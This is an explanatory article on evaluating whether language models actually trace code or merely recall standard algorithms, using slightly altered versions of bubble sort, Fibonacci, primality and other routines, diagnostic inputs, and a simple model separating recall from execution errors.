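# Testing whether language models execute code or recall it, using slightly altered standard algorithms

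## Why does a correct output not show that a model followed the code?

A language model can often state what a short program returns without running it. Researchers call this task output prediction and use it to judge how well models understand code. But a model can get the output right while ignoring much of the program, as it can with bubble sort, one of the first sorting methods programming students learn.

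Bubble sort puts a list of numbers in order by comparing neighbours. In the programming language Python it looks like this:

```python
def f(numbers):
    last = len(numbers) - 1
    for done in range(last):
        for k in range(last - done):
            if numbers[k] > numbers[k + 1]:
                numbers[k], numbers[k + 1] = numbers[k + 1], numbers[k]
    return numbers
```

The fifth line compares a number with the one to its right, and the sixth swaps them if the left one is larger. Large numbers move to the right, so [3, 1, 2] comes back as [1, 2, 3]. Changing the > in the fifth line to < moves small numbers to the right instead, so the same input comes back as [3, 2, 1].

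Suppose a model reads the changed program and answers [1, 2, 3], which is what the unaltered algorithm would return but is wrong here. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a model that has seen a sorting routine many times guesses the usual sorted list without tracing the data. The same guess about the original program would have been correct, and the output alone would not show whether the model had guessed or traced the code.

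### Running a program and scoring a prediction

A program is a list of instructions that change stored values, and an interpreter is the software that carries those instructions out. The stored values at a given moment make up the program's state. A trace is the written record of those states as the program runs. For the two versions of bubble sort on [3, 1, 2], a short trace looks like this:

| Comparison | Original, with > | Altered, with < |
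|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 1: swap, giving [1, 3, 2] | 3 and 1: no swap, still [3, 1, 2] |
| Second | 3 and 2: swap, giving [1, 2, 3] | 1 and 2: swap, giving [3, 2, 1] |
| Third | 1 and 2: no swap | 3 and 2: no swap |

To score output prediction, an experimenter runs the program through an interpreter and records the result. The model receives the program and the input, and the experimenter compares its answer with the recorded one. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, who tested models on altered standard algorithms among other programs, write the accuracy over N programs as

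accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ψ(x, pᵢ) = Ω(pᵢ)]

Here ψ(x, pᵢ) is the model's answer when given instruction x and program pᵢ, Ω(pᵢ) is the interpreter's result, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Differences in style usually do not affect the score. For example, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) extracts the predicted value from the model's response and passes it through a Python expression evaluator, so that a different kind of quotation mark does not count as an error.

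The formula does not depend on how the model reached its answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, call this problem "right answer, wrong logic". They are concerned with training, where checking only the final value rewards any reasoning that reaches the correct one, even if it contradicts what the program does. A test scored this way also gives credit for such reasoning.

### Recall, shortcuts and step-by-step execution

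There are at least three ways for a model to arrive at [1, 2, 3] from the original bubble sort.

The model may use recall. In that case, the nested loops and the swap look like bubble sort, which puts lists in ascending order, so the model puts 1, 2 and 3 in ascending order without using the direction of the comparison.

The model may take a shortcut by reading the comparison, correctly working out that this program sorts in ascending order, and then ordering the numbers without simulating each swap. A clearer example is a loop that adds 2 to a counter ten times, starting from 1. The model can calculate 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 without stepping through the loop.

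Or it may execute the program step by step, carrying the list through each comparison as in the table above.

Recall, a shortcut and execution all give the correct output on a standard algorithm, because the code does what the algorithm is known for. But they depend on the code in different ways. Changing > to < in a sorting algorithm's comparison makes both a correct shortcut and correct execution give [3, 2, 1], while recall still gives [1, 2, 3].

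Models sometimes produce the correct output without simulating the code step by step. La Malfa and colleagues gave several models the code of eight sorting routines, with lists of 10 to 40 random integers. On the longest lists, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote much shorter responses than on the shorter lists but was still accurate. It had stopped simulating the code and simply output the sorted list, which La Malfa and colleagues call a "lazy execution regime". GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, kept simulating on long lists. Two other findings also suggest that models don't always follow the code. Accuracy depended only weakly on how many operations a routine needs, although a model that performs every operation should make more mistakes when there are more of them. Accuracy was also higher on well-known routines, such as insertion sort, than on less common ones.

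The short responses could come from recall or from a shortcut. A model that had read the code properly and recognized that it sorts would not need to write out hundreds of comparisons either. With an unaltered routine, we can't tell which the model did.

The advantage of shortcuts is clearer with nested loops, where one loop runs inside another and the number of steps multiplies. In the same study, GPT-4 outscored Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, on deeply nested loops while writing less. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the responses and found that GPT-4 inferred the final value from the pattern of the loops, while Llama-3-70B tried to follow the instructions in order. So a shortcut can be more accurate than simulating the code step by step, at least for a model that simulates unreliably.

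Some shortcuts happen inside the network and don't show in the text it writes. One example involves parity, which is whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. An interpreter would keep a running tally. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can work out parity without a tally. Its first layer finds the parity of each pair of digits, the next layer combines pairs into fours, and so on, so eight digits need three layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found related mechanisms in models they trained to report the order of objects after a series of swaps. Some models combined the swaps in groups. Others first used parity to rule out some of the possible orders, then combined groups.

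This shortcut is not execution under the definition used here, because the model does not carry the state through the instructions in order. But the answer still depends on the swaps, and changing one would change the result. Shortcuts are less clearly distinct from execution than either is from recall.

A model can predict a program's final output correctly and still get the intermediate values wrong. A newer benchmark, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 400 combinations of program and input, asking for the final output of each and for the values of certain variables partway through a loop. The strongest setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, got 308 final outputs right (77.0%) but only 262 sets of mid-loop values (65.5%). In at least 46 cases, then, the model gave the right final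 output and the wrong mid-loop values, which a test of final outputs alone would have missed. This does not prove that it took a shortcut in those cases. The model answered the two questions in separate sessions, and the mid-loop question required several values in a fixed format, so it may simply have been harder.

### What a model has to have memorised

"Memorisation" usually means something narrower than "recall" does here. The common test for word-for-word memorisation, which *FictionalQA* (2025) adopts, splits a training text in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. With code, a model passes this test if it can complete somebody's published bubble sort character for character.

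Code can also survive in a model without its wording. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions that a model rewrites in different words with the same behaviour. They gave models the opening of a function from their training data and let them finish it. Then a coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. A function counted as functionally memorised under three conditions:

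- The two versions agreed on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their texts overlapped little.
- A comparison model without the same exposure to that code failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Across four open models, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions qualified. Comparing the texts alone missed more than 90% of the functions that running the code had flagged.

Both tests concern code that a model writes. In output prediction, the model is given the code and has only to state its output. The relevant kind of recall is an association between how a routine looks and its usual result. A model that has memorised bubble sort might still trace the given version faithfully, while one that can't reproduce any published copy might see two loops and a swap and answer with the list in ascending order. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, draws a related distinction between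 holding an algorithm as a description of its steps and holding it as a behaviour that the network itself carries out.

A model can sort the list [3, 1, 2] correctly without following the code or having seen that list before, because it can recall that this routine sorts in ascending order and apply that to any list. Fresh random inputs therefore protect a test against memorised answers to particular questions, but not against recall of what the routine usually does.

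### Answering directly, writing out steps, using a tool

A model's score depends heavily on the test conditions. The model may state the output directly, or it may first write out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. Reasoning models, which now include most leading systems, are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. A model with a code tool can instead run the program in an interpreter and copy the result.

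Tests of output prediction don't let models use a code interpreter, because a correct answer obtained with one would mostly show that the interpreter works. La Malfa and colleagues evaluated only models without access to an interpreter, and Chen and colleagues switched off tools, retrieval and code execution.

Many tests let the model write out steps, which helps a great deal. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% over all tasks with high reasoning effort and 25.2% with the provider's minimal setting. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's research group FAIR presents a model it trained partly on traces of running Python programs. On a standard set of short functions, this model got 66.6% right when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote a full line-by-line trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The reasoning was more than twice as long as the traces.

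A small example from La Malfa and colleagues shows how answering directly can lead to errors. A model had to give the results of five separate loops, each with ten iterations, without showing any working. It got four right but answered −1 for the third loop, which multiplied 1 by −1 ten times and so gives 1. Written steps would have given it a place to keep track of the sign.

Still, written steps do not show whether a model executed the code or recalled the algorithm. A model can write a genuine trace, but it can also write that the function is a bubble sort and then list the numbers in ascending order.

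### Why anyone wants models to do this unaided

The practical argument for having models predict a program's output, even though interpreters are fast and exact, is that programmers do this all the time. Spiess and colleagues point to diagnosing failures, restructuring code and adding features, all of which require knowing what a program will do on a given input. A model that helps with such work has to predict the effect of a change before the code runs, and some code is hard to run because parts of its environment are missing. The FAIR group argues more broadly in *CWM* that models that learn from code as text learn what it looks like, but writing good code requires knowing what it does.

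In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends their earlier study, La Malfa and colleagues use code as a convenient stand-in for other tasks that require carrying out a procedure without error, such as following a series of exchanges between two people. This depends on the model following the code. If it recognises a well-known algorithm and supplies the usual result, its score is weak evidence of how well it would follow an unfamiliar procedure.

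Predicting outputs and doing useful programming work are at least partly separate skills, which somewhat weakens the practical argument. In one experiment from the CWM work that Chen and colleagues cite, adding execution traces to a smaller model's training raised its score on output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on repairing real software stayed at about 18%.

### CRUXEval, the usual test

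Most work on output prediction refers to *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with one input and the resulting output. In the output-prediction half, the model has to complete a statement of the form "f(input) == ??", and the answer is correct if Python evaluates the completed statement as true. The other half asks for an input that would produce a given output.

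Gu and colleagues generated these functions with Code Llama 34B, a code model from Meta, rather than collecting them from existing software. They asked it to write functions around 69 basic Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and got about 102,000. They then filtered out functions with heavy arithmetic, random behaviour or a long running time, to keep problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without notes. The final 800 are a random sample of what remained.

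One item removes all trailing "a"s from a string and then all trailing "e"s. For "xxxxaaee", the first operation does nothing, because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is what the opposite order would give.

In 2024, GPT-4 scored 63% on output prediction when it answered directly and 81% with chain of thought. Two years later, the best models score nearly the same on the original items. Spiess and colleagues measured about 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2's score fell by about twenty points when the inputs changed.

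CRUXEval's functions are mostly short, unusual combinations of operations, with no well-known result to recall. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model read the code than a correct answer on bubble sort would be. For the same reason, the benchmark provides little evidence about what a model does when the code looks familiar. Testing this requires a program similar enough to a standard algorithm that a model might give the standard answer, but with a different correct output.

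## How is a standard algorithm altered so that only its output changes?

Changing the > in bubble sort to a < makes a good altered version because it changes the output but leaves the rest of the code and the number of comparisons the same. Other algorithms are harder to alter this cleanly. If the altered version is also longer or more complicated than the original, a model may get it wrong for that reason alone, so a lower score won't show that the model was recalling anything.

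La Malfa and colleagues built five pairs of standard and altered algorithms for their 2024 study and reused them in 2025. They describe each altered version as a slight variation with the same code length and computational complexity. This is roughly true, but some altered versions take more work to execute, and some of the code does not do what its description says.

### What should stay the same

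Length matters because a longer program gives a model more to read and more places to slip.

The two programs should also have the same order of running time, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A loop that runs n times takes twice as many steps when n doubles, so its running time is of order n, written O(n). Bubble sort makes about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the work, and the running time is O(n²). The order leaves out constant factors, so a loop that does three operations on each of its n passes and a loop that does one are both O(n).

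The control structure, meaning the arrangement of loops and branches, should match too, because a model that can trace one loop may fail on two nested loops. The function names should not identify the algorithm. The name `fibonacci` may prompt a model to give the standard answer whatever the code does, so La Malfa and colleagues call their standard functions f and their altered ones g. They also wrote each function in the form that appears most often on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, so a model is likely to have been trained on many examples of that form.

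The altered algorithm has to produce a different output from the standard one, at least on the inputs the test uses. The output should still be of the same type, such as a number or a list, so that the format alone does not show the model that the standard answer is wrong.

### Fibonacci and Padovan numbers

In the Fibonacci sequence each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the Padovan sequence each number is the sum of the numbers two and three places back, which gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7. The two routines look like this side by side:

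```
def f(n):                        def g(n):
    a, b = 0, 1                      a, b = 1, 1
    if n <= 1:                       c, d = 1, 1
        return n
    else:
        for i in range(1, n):        for i in range(3, n+1):
            c = a + b                    d = a + b
            a = b                        a = b
            b = c                        b = c

c = d
        return b                     return d
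```

For n = 10, the Fibonacci routine returns 55 and the Padovan routine returns 12. For n = 20, they return 6765 and 200. (These outputs, and the others given for the five pairs, come from working through the code by hand and are not results from the study.)

The alteration changes the rule that generates the sequence, although La Malfa and colleagues describe it as a change to the return condition. The Padovan routine is one line shorter because it has no special case for small n. However, it has a fourth variable to track and makes four assignments on each pass through the loop instead of three. At n = 10, that comes to 32 assignments inside the loop, compared with 27. The Padovan numbers stay much smaller, which makes the additions easier, so it isn't obvious which routine should be harder for a model.

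### Bubble sort in two directions

The altered bubble sort puts the list in descending order. The printed code does this by rewriting the comparison instead of just flipping the sign:

```
standard:   if v[j] > v[j+1]:
altered:    if 0 > v[j] - v[j+1]:
```

The routine swaps two numbers exactly when the left one is smaller, because only then is the difference in the altered line below zero. Both versions make 45 comparisons on a list of ten numbers, but each comparison in the altered version includes a subtraction that a plain < would avoid.

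The number of swaps can differ as well. If all the numbers in a list are different, exactly one of the two versions will swap any given pair. A list nearly in ascending order therefore needs few swaps in the standard version and many in the altered one. On randomly shuffled lists, both versions make the same number of swaps on average.

La Malfa and colleagues also tried a more convoluted descending sort, on which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 scored zero. It replaces the swap with two lines. The first stores the larger of two neighbours on the left, and the second is supposed to store the smaller on the right. But if the smaller number was on the left, the first line has already overwritten it. The routine therefore turns [3, 1, 2] into [3, 2, 2], and it only sorts lists that are already in descending order. A model that answers [3, 2, 1] is marked wrong, even though that is the output the code's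 writers intended.

### A sum and an alternating sum

The standard routine adds up whole numbers, and the altered one adds the even numbers and subtracts the odd ones:

```
def f(n):                  def g(n):
    tot = 0                    tot = 0
    for i in range(n):         for i in range(n):
        tot += i                   tot += (i if i%2==0 else -i)
    return tot                 return tot
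```

In Python, `range(n)` starts at 0 and stops at n − 1, so for n = 10 the standard routine adds the numbers from 0 to 9 and returns 45. The well-known formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, n(n + 1)/2, gives 55. The altered routine returns (0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8) − (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9) = −5.

This makes a wrong answer to the altered version unusually informative. A model that outputs 55 has probably applied the textbook formula without accounting for where the loop stops. One that outputs 45 seems to have accounted for the loop's limits but not the changed line. If the standard code had matched the formula, both mistakes would have produced the same number.

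### Whether n is prime, and whether n + 1 is

The standard routine for checking whether n is prime tries each whole number from 2 up to the square root of n. It returns False as soon as one divides n exactly, and True if none does. The altered version adds one line at the top, `n = n+1`, so it tests the next number instead. For n = 7, the standard routine returns True and the altered one returns False, because 8 is not prime.

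An extra addition is about the smallest possible alteration, and it leaves the order of running time unchanged, but the work on a particular input can still change a great deal. For n = 97, the standard routine tries eight divisors before returning True, while the altered one tests 98 and stops at the first divisor, 2. For n = 96, the altered routine tries eight divisors and the standard one stops at 2. A balanced mix of odd and even test inputs would reduce this problem.

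### Collatz sums

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number. If the current number is even, the next one is half of it. If it is odd, the next one is three times it plus 1. The routine stops at 1. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

La Malfa and colleagues describe the standard version as a sum of Collatz numbers and the altered version as the sum of the even numbers in the sequence. La Malfa and colleagues print only the altered routine, which looks like this with comments added:

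```
s = n                    # start the total at n
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:       # n is even
        n = n // 2       # halve it
        s += n           # add the halved number
    else:                # n is odd
        n = 3 * n + 1    # triple it, add 1, leave the total alone
return s                 # the final total
```

Starting from 3, the whole sequence adds up to 49 and its even terms add up to 40, but the printed routine returns 23. It sums the starting number, odd or even, and every number it reaches by halving. It leaves out only 10 and 16, which it reaches by tripling.

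The routine is still usable as an altered version, since a model that recalled the full sum would answer 49. But taking the expected answer from the description would cause a correct prediction to be marked wrong. La Malfa and colleagues avoid this problem by taking expected answers from an interpreter. When writing such programs by hand, it is easy to produce one that doesn't match its description, and the broken descending sort is another example.

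### Inputs that can tell the two versions apart

An altered version is only useful on inputs where it returns something different from the standard algorithm. On any other input, recall and execution lead to the same answer. Inputs that do separate the two versions are diagnostic inputs, and every pair has some that are not diagnostic:

| Pair | Example input | Standard output | Altered output | Inputs on which they agree |
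|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci / Padovan | 10 | 55 | 12 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Ascending / descending sort | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 1] | Lists without two different numbers |
| Sum / alternating sum | 10 | 45 | −5 | 0 and 1 |
| n prime / n + 1 prime | 7 | True | False | 51 of the numbers from 1 to 100 |
| Collatz sum / altered Collatz sum | 3 | 49 | 23 | 1, 2, 4, 8 and other powers of 2 |

(The Collatz row assumes that the standard version adds every term.)

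This is a minor problem for most of the pairs. If Fibonacci and Padovan were tested on every n from 1 to 10, a model that always recalled the Fibonacci number would score 30% on the altered version, but using larger inputs solves that.

Primality is a more serious case. There are 25 primes from 1 to 100, and 26 from 2 to 101. The two routines give different outputs when exactly one of n and n + 1 is prime. The only consecutive integers that are both prime are 2 and 3, so the outputs differ on 25 + 26 − 2 = 49 of the first 100 inputs. A model that ignored the extra line would still score 51% on the altered version. The problem is worse for inputs up to 1,000, where primes are rarer and the routines agree on 666 inputs. A model that always output False would get 74 of the first 100 inputs right on the altered version.

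We can write this down more generally. Suppose a share d of the test inputs is diagnostic. A model recalls the standard answer on a share r of the questions, chosen at random, and executes the code correctly on the rest. Then

accuracy on the altered version = 1 − r × d

If a model recalls the standard answer half the time and otherwise executes the code correctly, it will score about 50% on descending bubble sort, where nearly every random list is diagnostic, but about 75% on primality, where only 49% of inputs are diagnostic (d = 0.49). So scores on different pairs are not comparable unless the test uses only diagnostic inputs.

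Restricting primality to its 49 diagnostic inputs lowers the score for pure recall to zero. But primality has only two possible answers, so any mistake on these inputs matches the standard answer, even if the model didn't recall it. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, avoid this problem by excluding programs with true-or-false outputs when they count how often a model gives the answer for the other version.

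Some alterations change the output only on unusual inputs. *MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the effect of changes to programs in MLIR, a framework for the lower-level code that compilers work on. One example program finds the largest number in each row of a table. The original starts from minus infinity, so that any number in the row will replace the starting value. The altered version starts from 0, which makes no difference to a row such as [−5, 2] but changes the answer for [−5, −2] from −2 to 0. Maganti and colleagues run each pair of programs on one fixed set of inputs, and they note that this method will label two programs equivalent if they differ only on other inputs.

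### Equal running time does not mean equal difficulty

The alternating sum shows most clearly that two programs can differ in difficulty even when both are O(n) and five lines long. On each pass through the loop, the standard version does one addition, while the altered version checks whether i is even and then adds or subtracts.

Suppose a model never recalls anything and gets each small operation right 99% of the time, independently of the others. If the standard sum takes ten additions, the model will get it right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If the altered version takes twenty operations, ten parity checks and ten additions or subtractions, the model will get it right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The extra operations alone cause this drop of roughly nine points. The 99% is only illustrative and real models' errors are less regular, but extra steps will tend to lower their scores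 in the same way.

The altered algorithm can often match the original more closely. In the alternating sum, replacing `tot += i` with `tot = i - tot` makes the signs alternate without a parity check. This version performs one subtraction per pass and returns 5 for n = 10. A model that expands the sum has to handle some negative signs, but the loop is about as simple as the original.

Changing `c = a + b` to `c = a + i` in a Fibonacci routine alters a single character. The new routine still has ten lines, with three assignments and one addition per pass, but it returns 25 instead of 55 for n = 10. For n = 7, however, both versions return 13. Such a match is hard to spot by reading the code, so it is worth running both versions on every planned input.

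Changing the + in that line to a − would be an equally small edit but a poor one, because the altered routine produces Fibonacci numbers with alternating signs. For n = 10 it returns −55, so a model could recall 55 and then only have to work out the sign. Descending bubble sort has a similar weakness, since its output is the standard answer in reverse.

### Generating altered programs automatically

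Five pairs are few enough to check by hand, but in such a small sample of programs, one awkward pair can affect the overall result a lot. Yang and colleagues generate altered versions automatically by adapting mutation testing, a software engineering method that checks how good a program's tests are by introducing a small fault and seeing if the tests catch it. They use the faulty programs as new questions for language models.

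Their method takes a program and an input and works as follows:

1. It makes every available single edit to the program. An edit can replace an arithmetic operator (+ becomes −), a comparison (< becomes <=), a logical operator ("and" becomes "or"), a keyword ("continue" becomes "break") or a number (1 becomes 0).
2. It runs each edited program on the input, and throws away any that crash or return the original output.
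3. Among those left, it picks the program that runs the most similar set of lines to the original, choosing at random if there is a tie.
4. If no edited program survives, it drops the original as well, so that every question still has a partner.

Bubble sort shows why the checks in step 2 are necessary. Changing > to >= makes the routine swap equal numbers but leaves the output the same, so the method discards the edit. Changing a number in the loop's limit can make the routine read past the end of the list and crash, and if it does, the method discards that edit too. Changing > to < passes both checks on [3, 1, 2]. Because the outputs must differ on the chosen input, every input in the finished test can help distinguish executing the altered code from recalling the original.

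Step 3 is meant to stop the altered program from becoming trivial, for example by returning on its second line. The check is fairly rough because it compares which lines run but not how often, so an edit that cuts a loop from fifty passes to five could still look like a perfect match.

Yang and colleagues applied this to 112 common list functions, including ten sorting algorithms and two search algorithms, with three inputs for each. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest the other 100 functions and to write the code for all 112. The functions have meaningful names, which the edits don't change, so an altered binary search may still be called `binary_search`. A model may therefore give the standard answer because of the name, without recognising the code, which makes this test different from the one by La Malfa and colleagues.

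A language model can also write the alterations. In *MLIRBench*, Maganti and colleagues give a model the original program and a type of change to make, ranging from renaming and changed parameters to different operators, new structure and deliberate errors. This allows larger changes than a list of single edits would. The model often produces invalid code, so an automatic check can send it back for up to three more attempts. The researchers then run both programs and compare the results exactly, rather than relying on the model to judge whether its alteration counts as a change.

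### Why two programs are not enough

Suppose a model gets 95% on a standard algorithm and 60% on its altered version. The model might normally get 60% on programs of that size, but do better on the standard one because it knows the answer. Or it might normally get 95%, but do worse on the altered version because that version looks so much like the standard one. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much familiarity raised the first score and how much it lowered the second.

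A third program can separate them. It should be as long and as complicated as the other two, but resemble nothing well known. We can then split the 35-point gap into two parts:

- help from familiarity = score on the standard program − score on the unfamiliar program
- harm from interference = score on the unfamiliar program − score on the altered program

If the model scores 70% on the unfamiliar program, familiarity has raised the standard score by 25 points and interference has lowered the altered score by 10 points.

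It is hard to find a program that is unfamiliar to a model. Padovan numbers are unsuitable because they are named and described in the mathematical literature, and a descending sort is unsuitable too. Recent code may also be familiar. Yang and colleagues collected solutions to programming contests held after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o correctly predicted the output of 89.4% of the original solutions but only 79.6% of the altered versions, which suggests that the original solutions still contained familiar patterns.

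Yang and colleagues therefore also built programs at random. They defined a small language of list operations, such as taking the last item or joining two lists, then automatically combined these operations and translated the results into Python. They excluded pointless code, such as comparing a value with itself, and programs that ignored an input. From the thousands that remained, they chose 100 with lengths spread evenly from 4 to 24 lines. One takes two lists and removes the first two items from the second. It then returns the last item of the first list if that list starts with a number above 1, and otherwise returns what is left of the second. Probably no one needs this program, so a model is unlikely to have seen it before.

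They altered the random programs in the same way as the common ones, so each model has four scores. The table shows three of the ten models they tested: an open code model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, GPT-4o, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Model | Common functions | Common functions, altered | Random programs | Random programs, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
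| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

For DeepSeek-Coder, the subtraction gives 46 points of help and about 8 of interference. On this reading, most of its large drop comes from an inflated score on common functions. GPT-4o's drop is smaller and more evenly split, with about 9 points of help and 11 of interference. o3-mini's score hardly drops at all.

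These figures are rough because Yang and colleagues did not match each random program to a common function. The random programs use names like `f1` and `v1`, and their operations have no obvious purpose, which could make them harder to read for reasons other than unfamiliarity. If so, the subtraction overstates the help and understates the interference.

The last column is stronger evidence because it compares random programs with altered copies of themselves. Scores barely change there, and GPT-4o's rises slightly, but they should have fallen if the edits made programs harder to execute. Added difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-4o lost 20 points, and DeepSeek-Coder 54, when the same kinds of edit were made to common functions.

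Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models treated the common functions and the random programs differently. They showed each model an original program and its altered version together, without saying that one was altered, and asked it to predict the output of whichever it was more confident about. The models picked the original between 79% and 99% of the time for the common functions, but only about half the time for the random programs, as would be expected if neither version was more familiar.

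## Which mistakes does recall predict, and which does faulty execution predict?

A model can give a wrong answer on an altered version because it recalled the standard algorithm or because it made a mistake while following the code. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors, but the wrong answers usually look different, and their number changes differently as the program runs for longer.

Descending bubble sort on [2, 4, 1, 3] should return [4, 3, 2, 1]. A model that recalls ordinary bubble sort answers [1, 2, 3, 4]. A model that executes the code has to make six comparisons and three swaps, and the effect of a slip depends on where it happens. If the model misses the second swap, it ends with [4, 2, 1, 3]. If it misses the third, it ends with [4, 2, 3, 1]. If it misses the first, it still ends with the correct answer, because later comparisons fix the order.

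Ten different numbers have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Slips in execution can lead to many of them, while recall leads to one.

A correct shortcut leaves neither mark. It gives the right output for both versions and has few intermediate steps where a model could slip.

| | Recall | Execution with slips | Correct shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard algorithm | High | Depends on the number of steps | High |
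| Accuracy on the altered version | Near zero on diagnostic inputs | About the same as on the standard one | High |
| Typical wrong answer on the altered version | The standard answer | Many different answers | Few wrong answers |
| Effect of a longer run | Small | More errors | Small |

Length has a small effect on recall, because a model that recalls "this sorts in ascending order" still has to write out the sorted list and may drop a number from a long one. Such an answer does not exactly match the output of either version, so it helps to count near matches as well as exact ones.

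### How slips add up

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of being correct after T steps is (1 − e)^T. If e is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. La Malfa and colleagues use the same formula for programs made of several independent loops, with one chance of error per loop.

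Real models don't have a constant error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of several common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the facts they needed and nothing to plan, so a mistake was a failure of execution. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

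The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy on later turns fell further. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models. These models also managed much longer runs, with GPT-5 carrying out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

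So the formula probably overestimates how well models do on long runs when they answer without reasoning. For bubble sort it can also underestimate how well they do, since the algorithm corrects some slips by itself.

### Estimating recall from two scores

We can combine recall and execution in a simple mixture. (This is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies.) Suppose a model recalls the standard answer on a share m of the questions and executes the code on the rest. Recall is always right on the standard algorithm and always wrong on the altered version, so

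accuracy on the standard algorithm = m + (1 − m)(1 − e)^T

accuracy on the altered version = (1 − m)(1 − e)^T

The two lines differ only by m, so the gap between the scores is the share of questions on which the model recalls.

Suppose a model sorting lists of ten numbers scores 96% on ordinary bubble sort and 36% on the descending version. The gap implies that it recalls the ordinary algorithm on 60% of questions (m = 0.60) and executes the code on the other 40%. Its 36% score on the descending version comes entirely from executing the code, so it succeeds in 90% of those attempts (0.36/0.40). Bubble sort makes 45 comparisons on ten numbers, and solving (1 − e)^45 = 0.90 gives an error rate of e ≈ 0.0023, or about one slip in every 430 comparisons.

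The mixture also predicts what the wrong answers should be. Out of 100 answers on the descending version, 36 should be right, 60 should be the standard answer and 4 should be something else. The standard answer should therefore make up 60 of the 64 errors, or about 94%. In general,

expected share of standard answers among errors = gap ÷ error rate on the altered version

This needs only the two accuracies. A researcher can work it out first and then count the wrong answers to see if it holds.

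If the count is far lower, recall alone does not explain the gap, and something else must be making the descending version hard for this model. Suppose only 32 of the 64 errors are the standard answer. Then the model recalled on about 32 questions and tried to execute the code on the other 68. It got 36 of those right, or 53%, well below the 90% assumed in the mixture.

Longer lists provide another check. With m and e fixed at the values above, the mixture predicts:

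| Length of list | Comparisons | Standard algorithm | Altered version | Gap | Standard answers among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 96% | 36% | 60 points | 94% |
| 20 | 190 | 86% | 26% | 60 points | 81% |
| 40 | 780 | 66% | 6% | 60 points | 64% |

Both scores fall, but the gap between them stays the same. The model recalls just as often, but standard answers make up a smaller share of errors because slips add more errors of other kinds. When comparing lists of different lengths, it is therefore better to measure standard answers as a share of all answers. That share should stay at 60%.

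If the model never recalled anything, the same starting scores would change very differently as the input grew. The model would need an error rate about 25 times higher on the descending version to score 96% and 36% by execution alone. With 20 numbers, it would score about 84% on the standard algorithm and 1% on the descending version, so the gap would widen to 83 points.

All of these estimates are rough because the samples are small. La Malfa and colleagues ran 50 simulations of each algorithm and each altered version. At that sample size, scores of 96% and 36% would put m anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.74.

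### When the assumptions fail

The mixture assumes that the standard and altered versions are equally difficult to execute. If the altered version takes more work, some of the accuracy gap comes from slips in execution. In the earlier alternating-sum example, the extra operations alone lowered the model's accuracy by about nine points. Fitting the mixture would attribute this drop to 9% recall and predict that nearly half the errors on the alternating sum are the standard answer. Few or none of them would be, so counting the errors that match the standard answer would reveal the mistake.

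**Equal recall.** A model may recall less often on the altered version because the changed line makes the code look less familiar. Write s for the chance that execution succeeds. The gap then equals

(1 − s) × recall rate on the standard algorithm + s × recall rate on the altered version

If a model executes code well, the gap between its scores on the standard and altered versions mostly reflects how often it relies on recall for the altered one. If it executes code badly, the gap mostly reflects how much recall helps on the standard one.

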